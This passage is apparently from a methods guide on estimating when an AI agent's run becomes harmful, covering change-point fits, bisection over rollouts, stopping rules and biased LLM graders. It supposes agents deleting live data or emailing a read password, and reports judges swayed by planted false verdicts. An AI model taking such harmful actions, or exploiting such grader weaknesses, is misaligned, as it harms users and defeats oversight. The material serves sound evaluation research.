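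The usual chi-square cut-offs don't apply to this comparison, because neither the line nor the jump is a special case of the other. Instead, the investigator can simulate new counts from the fitted jump, fit both models to each simulated curve, and record how much better or worse the line fits, then repeat this with counts simulated from the fitted line. If the jump from 0.23 to 0.57 were real, the best line would fit worse than the jump by about 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. An advantage of 8.5 for the line is almost three standard deviations from that average, so a real jump would produce it at most about once in 500 data sets.

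The two simulations may also reject both models, for instance when the risk climbs slowly and then jumps at a delete command. If they reject neither model, there are too few rollouts to decide between them.

In fresh rollouts from the same ramp, the difference in score between the line and a jump at step 6 would have a standard deviation of nearly 6. The jump's location is also fitted to the data and can match the noise, so the jump model will sometimes outscore the line even when the true risk is a ramp. On the earlier abrupt series (2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 2, 14, 13, 15, 14), the jump scores 80.7 and the best logistic curve scores 64.9.

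A quicker check is to look for a trend within each of the two supposedly flat segments. In the ramp example, the counts climb from 2 to 7 before the split and from 9 to 14 after it. A standard trend test for proportions, combined over the two segments, gives p ≈ 0.02. In the abrupt series, neither segment shows a trend. The p-value is only approximate because the same counts determined the split.

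### Curves with flat and sloping parts

A straight line over a whole run can be as crude a model as a single jump. A more realistic model has a flat level, an even rise over w steps, and a second flat level. A jump is the case w = 1, so the investigator can fit w = 1, 2, 3 and so on to find which widths are consistent with the data. In the abrupt series, going from w = 1 to w = 2 lowers twice the log-likelihood by nearly 7, which is strong evidence for a rise within one step.

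Change-in-slope methods allow any number of such segments. *Detecting changes in slope with an L₀ penalty* (2017) fits a continuous curve made of straight pieces by minimising the squared error plus a penalty for each change in slope. It describes 2 log n, where n is the number of observations, as perhaps the most common penalty. For ten prefixes, that is 4.6. In the ramp example, adding bends to the straight line could improve the fit by at most 0.2, which is too little to offset the penalty for even one.

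A continuous curve can't jump, so it represents a jump as a steep piece one step long with a bend at each end. A jump therefore adds two penalties, whereas it would add only one in a model with flat levels. But the distance between the two bends estimates the width of the rise, and the investigator can fit the same model to a jump or a ramp without first deciding which one occurred.

*cpop* (2022) describes software for this method that accepts a different weight for each observation and lets the user choose the grid of positions at which the slope may change. Both features suit harm curves with unequal numbers of rollouts and uneven spacing. A natural weight for a prefix is K/[p(1 − p)], with p taken from a preliminary smooth fit, because using the raw fraction would give infinite weight to a prefix with no harmful rollouts.

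*cpop* contrasts this approach with trend filtering, which penalizes each change in slope in proportion to its size. Two bends of half the size then receive the same total penalty as one full bend, so the number of bends in the fitted curve doesn't reliably show whether a change was sharp.

Another option is to search many intervals for a single change each, as wild binary segmentation does. *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Detection of Multiple Change-points and Change-point-like Features* (2016) takes the narrowest interval whose test statistic exceeds a threshold, rather than the interval with the largest statistic. With a suitable threshold, such an interval should contain at least one change, and the narrowest is too short to contain two. This matters for changes in slope because, when an interval contains two, fitting only one can place it between them.

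The theory behind these methods assumes long series. *Consistency of a range of penalised cost approaches for detecting multiple changepoints* (2019) gives a penalty for which the fit finds the right slope changes as the series grows, if the noise is independent and normal with constant variance. Sixty binomial counts don't meet those conditions, so an investigator can instead set the penalty by simulating counts from a straight ramp and choosing a value for which the fit rarely adds a bend.

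A continuous curve also poorly fits a run in which the risk climbs and then jumps. BEAST can fit both the climb and the jump because its straight segments don't have to join up.

### How short a ramp the data can resolve

Suppose the harm probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over four steps, passing through 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. A jump model has to assign each of those three prefixes to one of its two levels. If the true probability is p and the model uses q, each rollout lowers twice the log-likelihood by an average of

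2 { p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] }.

Twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence per rollout is 0.12 when the true probability is 0.35 and the step model puts it at 0.2. It is also 0.12 for 0.65 against 0.8, and 0.45 for 0.5 against either level. With K rollouts at each prefix, the total is 0.69K if the two levels are fixed at 0.2 and 0.8. Refitting the levels reduces it to about 0.56K in a run of 20 prefixes with the rise in the middle.

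The ramp's lead varies between sets of rollouts, with a standard deviation of about twice the square root of the average lead. The last column of the table gives the chance of recognising the ramp with a test that mistakes a real jump for a ramp 5% of the time.

| K | Average lead of the ramp | Standard deviation | Chance of recognising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 68% |
| 16 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 91% |
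| 32 | 18 | 8.5 | over 99% |

These are best cases, because they assume the investigator already knows where the rise is and how large it is. With eight rollouts per prefix, a single run usually isn't enough to tell a jump from a ramp. The jump would fit better than the true ramp about one time in seven, even without a search for the best step. With 32 rollouts per prefix, the investigator should be able to distinguish a four-step rise of this size from a jump.

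For a rise of size δ spread evenly over s steps between long flat stretches, the average lead is about

Kδ²s / [12p(1 − p)].

It has to reach about 6 for an 80% chance of recognising the ramp, so the shortest ramp that can be recognised that often has about 74p(1 − p)/(Kδ²) steps. For a rise of 0.6, that is five or six steps at K = 8 and two at K = 32. For a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, it is about 58 steps at K = 32, which is too long to fit in most runs along with two flat stretches. Recognising a three-step ramp for this smaller rise takes around 700 to 800 rollouts per prefix.

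The typical error in locating a true jump is p(1 − p)/(Kδ²) steps, about 74 times smaller than the shortest ramp that can be reliably distinguished from a jump. An investigator who assumes a jump can therefore get a very precise location from data that can't rule out a ramp of several steps. With a rise of 0.6 and K = 8, the typical location error is under a tenth of a step, but the investigator would still fail to recognise a four-step ramp about a third of the time.

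### The isotonic fit and the concentration index

Shen and colleagues compute the concentration C, the largest change divided by the sum of the changes, from the isotonic fit because noise creates false changes in the raw estimates. These false changes inflate the sum, which can make an abrupt failure look gradual.

Suppose an investigator runs eight rollouts from each of eight prefixes, and the numbers of harmful rollouts are 3, 5, 2, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 8. The raw rises are 2, 2, 3 and 5, which add up to 12, although the count rises only 5 from the first prefix to the last. C is 5/12, or 0.42, so the rise counts as gradual. To get the isotonic fit, the investigator finds an estimate lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average (weighted by the number of rollouts), and repeats until the estimates never fall. This gives 3, then 3.25 four times, then 4, 4 and 8. The rises are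 now 0.25, 0.75 and 4, which add up to 5, so C is 0.80.

The problem grows with the number of prefixes. On a flat stretch at 0.5 with K = 8, each pair of neighbouring prefixes adds a false rise of about 0.10 on average, so 20 pairs add about 2.0. A real jump from 0.5 to 1 after that stretch would have a raw C of only about 0.2.

Shen and colleagues tested their procedure on 2,000 synthetic curves of success probability, 500 of each of four kinds, before measuring any real run. The raw index classified the shape correctly 49% of the time, and the isotonic version did so 92% of the time. The table gives the results for the isotonic version.

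| Kind of curve | Classified as a cliff | Drop detected | Near-certain failure certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 79% | 72% | 100% |
| High plateau, then one drop | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| Erosion | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Flat | 71% | 3% | 0% |

The 92% matches the average for the three kinds that contain a drop (79%, 97% and 99% correct), so it seems to exclude the flat curves. Shen and colleagues write that only 3% of flat curves were called cliffs, but their table gives this figure as the share with a detected drop. They also write that the 71% is not an error rate because C is undefined for a curve with no drop. That is true of the underlying curve, but noise gives the *estimated* curve some drops, and the program still returns a value of C. C is therefore meaningful only once the investigator has shown that the probability really changed. This needs to be shown only for part of a harmful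 run, since a change over the whole run is already certain.

Among curves with a drop, about a fifth of the cliffs were misclassified as erosion, but the reverse error almost never occurred.

### How far to trust the classification

Shen and colleagues' 17 abrupt and 30 gradual coding failures have a median C of 0.39, but the procedure locates the largest drop more reliably in the abrupt ones. In the simulated repeats described earlier, it found the exact step 39% of the time for abrupt failures and 22% for gradual ones. For the weaker agent, the figures were 66% and 12%.

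The cut-off of 0.5 is a convention, and the counts are sensitive to it. Four of the first agent's 17 abrupt failures have C = 0.50 after rounding, and two more have C = 0.53. Raising the cut-off to 0.55 would reduce the number of abrupt failures from 17 to 11 for the first agent and from 20 to 16 for the weaker agent. Reporting the values of C is therefore more informative than reporting only the two counts.

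For the weaker agent, nine of the 20 abrupt failures happened at the last step, when the agent submitted a wrong fix. Rollouts from just before the submission often still succeeded. The index correctly detects a large final drop in these runs, but the drop may show only that submitting ended the agent's chance to correct its mistake.

The isotonic fit also makes a ramp look more abrupt than it is, because the fit is a staircase. On a ramp from 0.1 to 0.7 over ten prefixes, each step accounts for 11% of the rise. With K = 8, the counts could easily be 1, 0, 3, 2, 2, 5, 3, 4, 6 and 5. The fit averages these into four levels (0.5, 2.33, 4 and 5.5), so C is 0.37 instead of 0.11.

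Wide spacing between prefixes also makes gradual rises look abrupt. Shen and colleagues published the shape after the initial coarse pass for the first ten runs of each agent. That pass classified 16 of the 20 runs as abrupt, but eight of those counted as gradual after further measurement.

Finally, the isotonic fit erases recoveries, including the two among the first agent's 47 curves and five among the weaker agent's 60. In one of these runs, on the Django web framework, the success count rose from 2 out of 8 at step 60 to 8 out of 8 at step 70, and the agent then lost all of that gain. The fit for that run never exceeds 0.40, so it hides the recovery and most of the later loss.

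Some of these recoveries may be due to chance. A recovery was counted when the 95% intervals of two neighbouring estimates didn't overlap. If the success probability is 0.5 at both prefixes, two batches of eight rollouts show such a rise about 0.2% of the time, and the 47 curves contain nearly 1,100 neighbouring pairs. With so few rollouts, smaller recoveries would go unnoticed. Plotting the raw estimates beside the fit shows where a recovery is possible, and extra rollouts at the two neighbouring prefixes can test it.

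### Summaries that still make sense on a ramp

An alternative to C is the length of the shortest window that contains at least half the total rise. On the isotonic fit, this window is one step long exactly when C is at least 0.5, so its length gives the same information as C about an abrupt rise. For a gradual rise, the length also shows how many steps it took for half the rise to occur, whereas C is only a low number.

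In the ramp example with K = 20, the shortest such window is four steps long. It could cover steps 3 to 6 or steps 6 to 9, so the data determine its length but not its position. In the noisier series with K = 8, C rises from 0.17 to 0.37, but the window has the same length and the same two possible positions. Noise can still shorten the window, because the search picks the steepest stretch. Resampling the rollouts at each prefix with replacement and recomputing the window shows how much its length varies.

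If someone has already proposed a step, the investigator can measure how much of the rise lies near it. Shen and colleagues use this to score the steps that language models marked as the first mistake. Write F for the isotonic fit of a harm curve, m for the proposed step and k for the tolerance. The share is

[F(m + k) − F(m − 1 − k)] / [F(T) − F(0)],

where T is the last step. With k = 1 the window covers three steps. On an even ramp of 60 steps, every proposal away from the ends scores 5%, which correctly indicates that no step is special. On a single jump, a proposal scores 100% if it is within one step and zero otherwise.

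On the 47 coding failures, the two best models captured 16% of the loss within one step, compared with 4% for a random step. Within three steps, they captured 23% and 26%, compared with 10% for a random step. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, ranked first by agreement with other models' labels but only fourth by the share of the loss it captured.

An investigator can also report when the probability passed a stated level. Shen and colleagues declare a coding run lost when the Wilson upper bound on its probability of success is below 0.15, and they call the first step that meets this rule the *point of no return*. With 24 rollouts, a step meets the rule only if none succeed, because the bound is 0.10 with no successes and 0.19 with one. For a harm curve, the matching claim is that the probability of harm is above 0.85.

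For the first agent, this point came a median of 2 steps after the largest drop when the failure was abrupt and 13 steps after it when the failure was gradual. For the weaker agent, the medians were 0 and 28 steps.

When the harm probability rises gradually, the certified step tends to come late. If all 24 of 24 rollouts must be harmful, a step has a 50% chance of passing only once the harm probability reaches about 0.97. With 100 rollouts, the investigator can allow up to eight harmless ones, and a step has a 50% chance of passing at about 0.91.

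Each bound also holds for one prefix, not for all prefixes jointly. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, Shen and colleagues certified the task as lost at step 76, yet all eight rollouts from step 96 succeeded. Their definition requires the bound to hold at every later step too, but their procedure doesn't check later steps once it has found the earliest certified one. In four of the 47 runs, the certified step comes before the largest drop in the fitted curve.

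Such reversals can be real changes in the probability, not just sampling errors. A run with a success probability of 0.10 can later reach 0.70, but because the true curve is a martingale, the chance of this is at most one in seven.

To claim that the probability of harm is at least 0.85 at all later steps, the investigator can start at the end of the run and work backwards, testing every prefix and stopping at the first one that fails. This needs no correction for the number of prefixes, because the claim is wrong only if the test wrongly passes the last prefix whose harm probability is below 0.85, which happens at most 5% of the time. With the exact bound, each prefix needs 19 rollouts, all of them harmful, to pass.

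The same method works forwards from the start of the run. If 29 out of 29 rollouts are harmless, the harm probability at that prefix is below 0.10 at the same error rate. An investigator could report, for example, that the risk was below 0.10 up to step 12 and above 0.85 from step 31, with at most a 10% chance that either claim is wrong. The interval between the two steps will usually be short for a jump and long for a ramp, and the investigator doesn't have to assume either shape.

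## Choosing where to spend a limited number of rollouts

An investigator with 300 rollouts for a 60-step run could start five from each prefix. If the harm probability jumps from 0.10 to 0.40 at one step, a scan of those counts finds the exact step only about half the time. Five-sixths of the rollouts start from prefixes more than five steps from the jump, too far to help much in locating it.

Bisection uses the same budget better. The investigator tests the middle prefix, decides whether the jump has already happened there, and continues in the half that must contain it. Six tests are enough for 60 steps, so each can use 50 rollouts. If the investigator concludes that the jump has happened when 12 or more rollouts are harmful, a test is wrong 0.3% of the time when the probability of harm is 0.10 and 0.6% when it is 0.40. All six tests are therefore right at least 96% of the time.

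Finding a larger jump takes far fewer rollouts. If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.95 in one step, three rollouts at each of the six midpoints are enough. The majority result at each midpoint is wrong at most 0.7% of the time, so the search finds the step with 18 rollouts and a probability of at least 95%.

### Bisection with noisy answers

Computer scientists call this problem noisy binary search. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) describes it with a row of coins whose unknown chances of heads never fall from one coin to the next. The task is to find two neighbouring coins whose chances lie on either side of a target level, or close to it. For a harm curve, each prefix is a coin and a harmful rollout is heads.

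The investigator has to choose the target, and a sensible choice for a harmful run is the level halfway between p(0) and 1. If the curve never falls, only the step that crosses this level could account for more than half of the total rise, because a step that large must start below the level and end above it.

The simplest method repeats the rollouts at each midpoint until the answer is reliable enough. The chances of error add up across midpoints, so keeping the total below 5% over six midpoints means keeping each below about 0.8%. A longer sequence has more midpoints, so each one needs slightly more rollouts. Karp and Kleinberg give two algorithms that avoid this increase. One keeps a weight for each possible location, and the other goes back to an earlier comparison when later rollouts contradict it.

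These refinements don't help with runs of ordinary length. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) estimate that both algorithms have such large constant factors that they need more flips than simple repetition at any practical size. Gretta and Price's own algorithm needed fewer flips than repetition in experiments with 1,000 or more coins, and 2.3 times fewer with a billion. An agent run of 60 steps is well below that range.

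Gretta and Price also relate the number of rollouts needed to information theory. By their formula, a rollout distinguishing a level of 0.10 from one of 0.40 provides at most 0.092 bits. Identifying one of 60 equally likely steps takes log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, so even an ideal method would need about 64 rollouts on average.

Simple bisection discards half the run after each test, so it can't recover from a wrong result. Probabilistic bisection keeps a probability for every possible location, tests near the median, and updates all the probabilities. Suppose the jump is equally likely to be at any of eight steps and each test is right 80% of the time. The investigator tests the prefix ending at step 4, and the result is that the jump comes later. The probability for each of steps 5 to 8 is multiplied by 2 × 0.8, rising from 0.125 to 0.20, while the probability for each of steps 1 to 4 is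 multiplied by 2 × 0.2, falling to 0.05. The median is now in step 6, so the next test is of the prefix ending at step 5 or 6. If the first result was wrong, later results can still raise the probabilities for the earlier steps.

Waeber, Frazier and Henderson showed in 2013, according to Gretta and Price, that this search converges geometrically, meaning the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each answer. *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* gives a new proof by following the sequence of tested points directly. Classical results of this kind assume that every answer is equally reliable, but on a harm curve, answers become less reliable as p(t) approaches the target.

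*Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) deals with this by repeating the test at one point until the combined answer reaches a chosen reliability. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) runs a batch at each point and estimates the reliability from the same responses. This is risky with small batches. If the harm probability at a prefix is exactly 0.5, the larger side of eight rollouts still holds 64% of them on average, so an investigator who took 0.64 as the reliability would be updating on noise.

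### Sampling where the expected information is greatest

Merck's detector chooses each rollout by a related rule. Write H(τ) for the entropy of the current probabilities over the jump's location τ, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Let y be the outcome of one more rollout from prefix t. The rule picks the t that maximises

H(τ) − E[H(τ | y)],

where E averages over the two possible outcomes. This is the amount by which the rollout should reduce the uncertainty.

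Suppose the jump is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, so H(τ) is 3.32 bits. With Merck's priors reversed for harm, the first rollout is harmful with probability 0.5 before the jump and 0.95 after it.

| Prefix for the first rollout | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.161 |
| 5 | 0.205 |
| 6 | 0.206 |
| 8 | 0.155 |
| 9 | 0.095 |

The rule picks prefix 6. Suppose the rollout is harmless, which has probability 0.05 if the jump is at steps 1 to 6 and 0.5 if it is at steps 7 to 10. The weights are 6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20, so steps 7 to 10 now have 87% of the probability, or 22% each. The entropy falls to 2.63 bits. A harmful rollout would have raised the probability of the first six steps to only 74% and left 3.26 bits. After the harmless rollout, the rule picks prefix 8, in the middle of steps 7 to 10.

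In a problem similar to choosing rollouts, looking only one step ahead works as well as planning the whole search. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, study a searcher who may ask whether the target lies in any chosen set of places. They prove that any policy that minimises the expected entropy after the next answer also minimises it at the end of the search. Merck's detector must also estimate the two harm levels as it runs, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply.

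Merck claims to need about a hundred times fewer rollouts, at least when the solution contains a clear error. The baseline uses 100 rollouts for every sentence, so any method that used 100 for a whole solution could achieve the same reduction. The outcomes measured were wrong answers in mathematics rather than harmful acts.

For agents, the rule has two practical drawbacks. Each choice of rollout depends on the result of the previous one, so an investigator can't run many at once without changing the rule. The rule also doesn't account for the length of a rollout, although one from step 5 may take ten times as many agent steps as one from step 55. Dividing the expected information by the expected number of remaining steps would correct for this.

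### A staged schedule and its simulated accuracy

Shen and colleagues used an adaptive schedule on failed coding runs, with rollouts done in batches. On average, screening at K = 8 took 111 rollouts per run, and bisecting up to three gaps of at least 0.25 took 35. Confirming the largest drop at K = 32 took another 72, and certifying the point of no return at K = 24 took 58. The later values of K include rollouts from earlier stages. Testing the steps that language models had named took a further 55 rollouts per run, but an investigator could skip this testing.

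In the simulated repeats described earlier, Shen and colleagues also tried cheaper versions of the schedule.

| Version | Rollouts | Exact step | Within three steps | Any drop found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full schedule | 276 | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| Without confirmation | 147 | 16% | 34% | 82% |
| Screening at K = 4 | 203 | 16% | 34% | 84% |
| Sparser screening | 230 | 28% | 50% | 57% |

With sparser screening, the rate of exact hits was 44% on abrupt curves and 19% on gradual ones, compared with 39% and 22% for the full schedule. Screening fewer prefixes used 46 fewer rollouts without clearly reducing accuracy.

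Cutting the number of rollouts at each screened prefix was a worse way to save rollouts. With K = 4, a single rollout changes the estimate by 0.25, and two prefixes that both have a true probability of 0.5 show a fall at least that large 36% of the time. If the threshold stays at 0.25, the schedule spends much of its budget following up falls that are only noise.

Without confirmation, the schedule reported a drop more often but identified the right step less often. This shorter version seems to leave out certification as well, because its 147 rollouts almost exactly match the number used by the first two stages. Confirmation alone would therefore add about 72 rollouts rather than 129. Without it, the search is right one time in six.

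Shen and colleagues also tried starting from a language model's guess. The schedule first tested the step that GPT-6.1 Sol had marked as the first mistake, and accepted it if the drop there was at least 0.25. It accepted the guess in only 40 of 940 replications and fell back on a search in the rest. On average, the schedule used 255 rollouts, and it found the exact step 27% of the time.

These figures may overstate accuracy for gradual failures, because the simulated curves came from isotonic fits, which make slopes look more abrupt than they are. The curves also come from coding failures, many of which began with a success probability near 0.5. The change should be much easier to locate in a harmful run where the probability of harm starts near zero and makes one large jump.

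### Gradual rises and reversals

Bisection returns a step even when the probability of harm rises gradually. If it rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 over 60 steps, a target of 0.3 leads to about step 15, a target of 0.5 to step 30 and a target of 0.7 to step 45. The curve crosses each target at the step returned, but none of these steps is a change point. Repeating the search with a second target is a useful check that takes few extra rollouts, since a jump that spans both targets gives the same step each time.

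The method also misses early rises that reverse. Suppose the harm probability is 0.2, rises to 0.8 between steps 10 and 20, falls back to 0.2, and jumps to 0.95 at step 50. The test at step 30 gives a low probability, so the search discards the first half. It finds the jump at step 50, but the investigator never learns that the agent had come close to causing harm and recovered.

A model with one change point fails less visibly. If Merck's reversed levels stay near 0.5 and 0.95, a rollout favours "after the jump" on average only at steps where the harm probability exceeds 0.78. On the even rise from 0.1 to 0.9, the posterior therefore settles near step 51 and concentrates there more with each rollout. The sampling rule makes this worse than equal allocation would, because it stops sampling the rest of the run, where the counts would have shown the slope.

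A search with fixed updates can also take longer than expected to settle. Gretta and Price point out that when many coins lie close to the target, the search moves among them without building up enough weight on any one. They therefore use the list of places the search visited, a fair share of which must be acceptable answers. If a search keeps moving around a stretch of ten steps, that is a sign that the probability changes slowly there.

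Screening misses small rises between the prefixes it samples. If the harm probability jumps from 0.10 to 0.25 between two screened prefixes, the estimates from eight rollouts at each differ by the threshold of 0.25 or more only 41% of the time. Screening can't detect a rise that reverses before the next screened prefix. On the even rise, the probability increases by only 0.07 across each five-step gap, but because of noise, the estimated difference still reaches the threshold in about a third of the gaps in the middle of the run. Bisection then picks an arbitrary step within one of those gaps.

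### When to stop adding rollouts

An investigator using an adaptive method may be tempted to add rollouts until a result looks convincing, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose two neighbouring prefixes have the same harm probability. The investigator adds eight rollouts to each, tests the difference at the 5% level, and repeats this up to ten times, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm is then about 19%. With no limit on the number of tests, it approaches 100%.

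One remedy is a stricter threshold that allows for every look. Frazier and colleagues use such a threshold to decide whether a probability is above or below 0.5. Add 1 for each harmful rollout and subtract 1 for each harmless one. After m rollouts, stop if the total is at least this far from zero in either direction:

√{2m [ln(m + 1) − ln γ]}.

If the probability is exactly 0.5, the chance that the test ever stops is at most γ. Otherwise, the test eventually stops, and it gives the wrong direction at most γ/2 of the time. With γ = 0.05, the test needs 11 rollouts with the same outcome to stop, whereas a fixed test at the 5% level needs six. If the true probability is 0.7, the test typically takes about 94 rollouts, roughly twice as many as a fixed test with 80% power.

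When a prefix's probability of harm is close to the target, the test needs an impractical number of rollouts. One step past the middle of the even rise, the probability is about 0.513, and the test would take around 38,000 rollouts. An investigator should therefore cap the number of rollouts at each prefix and treat an undecided test as informative. A large jump across the target would leave no prefix with a probability near it, so a prefix that stays undecided after a hundred rollouts is evidence against a large jump.

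A *confidence sequence* extends the idea to estimation. It gives an interval after every rollout, and with 95% probability *all* of these intervals contain the true value. One version uses the average likelihood from the Bayesian analysis. After x harmful rollouts out of m, it keeps every p for which

pˣ(1 − p)^(m − x) > x!(m − x)! / [20(m + 1)!].

The average likelihood divided by the likelihood at the true p is a martingale that starts at 1, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The investigator can therefore check the results as often as desired. The resulting interval is wider than the two-sided exact interval. With 0 harmful rollouts out of 30, its upper limit is 0.19, compared with 0.12 for the exact interval.

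Fixing the size of a fresh confirmation sample in advance is simpler and usually takes fewer rollouts. Shen and colleagues' certification stage has a fixed size of 24, but it includes the eight screening rollouts that led to the choice of the prefix. If the true success probability is 0.15, all 24 fail 2% of the time, but once the first eight have failed, the other 16 all fail 7.4% of the time. Discarding the first eight and running 24 new rollouts would keep the intended error rate.

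### A procedure for 300 rollouts on a 60-step run

The following plan combines coarse screening, bisection towards the halfway level and a fresh confirmation sample.

1. Run 24 rollouts from prefix 0 and eight from each of prefixes 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 55. This takes 112 rollouts.
2. Compute the halfway level, [1 + p̂(0)]/2. In the isotonic fit, find the five-step gap in which the harm probability crosses it. Prefix 60 counts as 1, because the run ended in harm.
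3. Bisect that gap with 16 rollouts at each midpoint until one step s remains. This takes at most three midpoints, or 48 rollouts.
4. Run 70 fresh rollouts from prefix s − 1 and 70 from prefix s, and use only these to estimate p(s − 1) and p(s). If s is the last step, run all 140 from prefix 59.

The investigator then applies two rules in order. The first names step s as the single step if

p̂(s) − p̂(s − 1) − [1 − p̂(0)]/2

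is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. This means that the step carries more than half the rise. The variance of the expression is the sum of the variances of p̂(s) and p̂(s − 1) and a quarter of the variance of p̂(0). Adding one harmful and one harmless rollout to each batch first prevents a standard error of zero.

If the first rule fails, the answer is "no single step" when the 95% Wilson interval at either fresh prefix lies entirely between 20% and 80% of the way from p̂(0) to 1, because a step with more than 80% of the rise would leave no prefix in that range. If neither rule applies, the result is undecided, and the investigator should use the threshold crossings described earlier to report a range of steps.

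Suppose the harm probability starts at 0.05. If it jumps from 0.10 to 0.90 at one step, the search finds that step more than 99% of the time, and the first rule almost always confirms it. If it jumps from 0.15 to 0.80, the procedure identifies the right step about 75% of the time. If two steps each account for half the rise, it reports one of them as the single step at most about 5% of the time. If the probability rises evenly over the whole run, each step adds only 0.016, so the procedure will practically never report a single step by mistake, and the fresh estimates usually fall in the range for "no single step". These figures assume that the rollouts are independent and that each is scored correctly.

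The "no single step" rule also assumes that the curve never falls. The harm probability could rise to 0.5, fall back to 0, and then the agent could cause the harm in one step. If the raw screening estimates fall by 0.5 or more between neighbouring prefixes, the investigator should rerun those two prefixes before applying the rule. If the reruns confirm the fall, the investigator should search each later rise separately.

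## Errors that more rollouts do not remove

More rollouts do not remove some errors in a harm curve. An error that affects every prefix equally distorts the curve's height. One that begins at a particular step is more dangerous because it looks just like a real jump, and extra rollouts make the false jump more statistically significant.

### A grader with constant error rates

Suppose the grader marks a harmless rollout as harmful with probability f, and a harmful one as harmless with probability g. The expected fraction of rollouts marked harmful is then

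(1 − p)f + p(1 − g) = f + (1 − f − g)p.

If f and g are the same at every prefix, the measured size of every jump is its true size multiplied by 1 − f − g. With f = 0.05 and g = 0.15, this factor is 0.8. A jump from 0.10 to 0.40 then appears as a jump from 0.13 to 0.37, and detecting it takes 50 rollouts per prefix instead of 32. The increase is much larger for rare harms, because false alarms outnumber real harms. A jump from 0.01 to 0.03 appears as a jump from 0.058 to 0.074, and detecting it takes about 3,800 rollouts per prefix instead of 769.

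Constant grading error rates shrink every change on the curve by the same factor, so they don't move the jump to another step or change the concentration C. The exception is the last step, where the investigator sets the estimate to 1 without grading any rollouts. If the grader misses a fraction g = 0.15 of harms and harm was already certain twenty steps earlier, the graded estimates level off at 0.85, and a false jump of 0.15 appears at the last step. At the same g, a prefix from which harm is certain passes the test for near-certain harm, which requires all 19 rollouts to be graded harmful, less than 5% of the time.

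The usual correction solves the formula for p:

p = (observed fraction − f) / (1 − f − g).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describe it and estimate f and g from examples whose true outcome is known. The correction puts the curve back on the right scale, but it doesn't make a jump easier to detect, because it magnifies the noise as much as the jump. It also needs a grader that catches some of the harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language-model judge had a recall, the share of real errors it catches, of about 0.2 for agents handling multi-turn transactions. A judge with that recall would shrink a jump of 0.30 to 0.06 even if it raised no false alarms. In the paper's main batch the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover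 the true rate.

### A grader that reacts to the prefix

A grader whose error rates change along the run can create a jump in the estimate. Suppose the true harm probability is 0.20 both before and after a step at which the agent does something alarming but harmless, such as listing the tables of the production database. Before that step, the grader's false-positive rate is f = 0.05 and its false-negative rate is g = 0.15, so the expected estimate is 0.21. After it, the grader sees the alarming step and flags more rollouts as harmful, with f = 0.30 and g = 0.05, so the expected estimate rises to 0.43. An ordinary test at the 5% level would falsely report a jump about 47% of the time at K = 32 and 92% of the time at K = 100.

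Correcting the judge's verdicts with a single estimate of f and g for the whole run can give a worse result than not correcting them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' accuracy on biology exam questions. The true difference was +0.048, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, gave −0.127. The judge's value of 1 − f − g was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, and correcting both models with the same error rates gave −0.330. A method that used separate human labels for each model gave +0.149, which has the right sign but is too large. The study used exam answers rather than harmful acts, but the same problem arises if the judge's error rates differ before and after a suspected jump.

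Some evidence suggests that context makes graders judge a run more harshly. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a false note saying that an expert had already found the agent's run to be a failure or a success. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it, even though the judges could run code and query databases. False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five datasets. The effect was about half as large when the claim appeared partway through the recorded run, which is the placement most like an alarming prefix. A prefix that looks bad but makes no claim about the outcome may have less effect, since a note that asserted nothing had no more effect than filler text.

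A grader's earlier verdicts can also bias its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models for yes-or-no judgments on code, online comments and meals. When the earlier answers in a conversation were mostly the same, the next verdict moved towards that answer by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as strong on items the model was unsure about. If an investigator grades all the rollouts from one prefix in a single conversation, the many harmful verdicts at a risky prefix could therefore lead to more harmful verdicts and exaggerate the jump. Temkit's remedy is a fresh conversation for each item. Telling the grader to ignore earlier verdicts is probably not enough. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of earlier scores on the numerical task where they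 were tested.

The better remedy is to grade without the shared prefix wherever the definition of harm allows it. If harm means the loss of live data, the investigator can check for it by querying the database after each rollout. If a language model has to judge, the investigator can show it only the final state and the steps after the prefix. This doesn't work when the harm combines an early act with a late one, such as reading a password at step 5 and emailing it at step 40. In that case the investigator can replace the prefix with a neutral statement of the relevant fact.

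To check a suspected jump, the investigator can grade the same rollouts twice, once with the full recorded prefix and once with the alarming step removed. This needs no new rollouts, and any change in the verdicts comes from the grader. People can also label a sample of rollouts from each side of the jump, without knowing which side each came from, to estimate f and g separately for each side.

Automatic tests don't arouse suspicion but can still be wrong. Shen and colleagues re-ran the tests on 46 of their agents' fixes and got the same result every time. The tests are therefore repeatable, but a flawed test would also repeat its wrong result.

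### Restoring the environment

Each rollout has to start from exactly the state the agent faced. If the agent starts a background process at step 20 and the restored copies of the environment lack it, rollouts start from the wrong state at every step from 20 onwards but not before. The estimated curve can then shift at step 20 even if the true curve does not.

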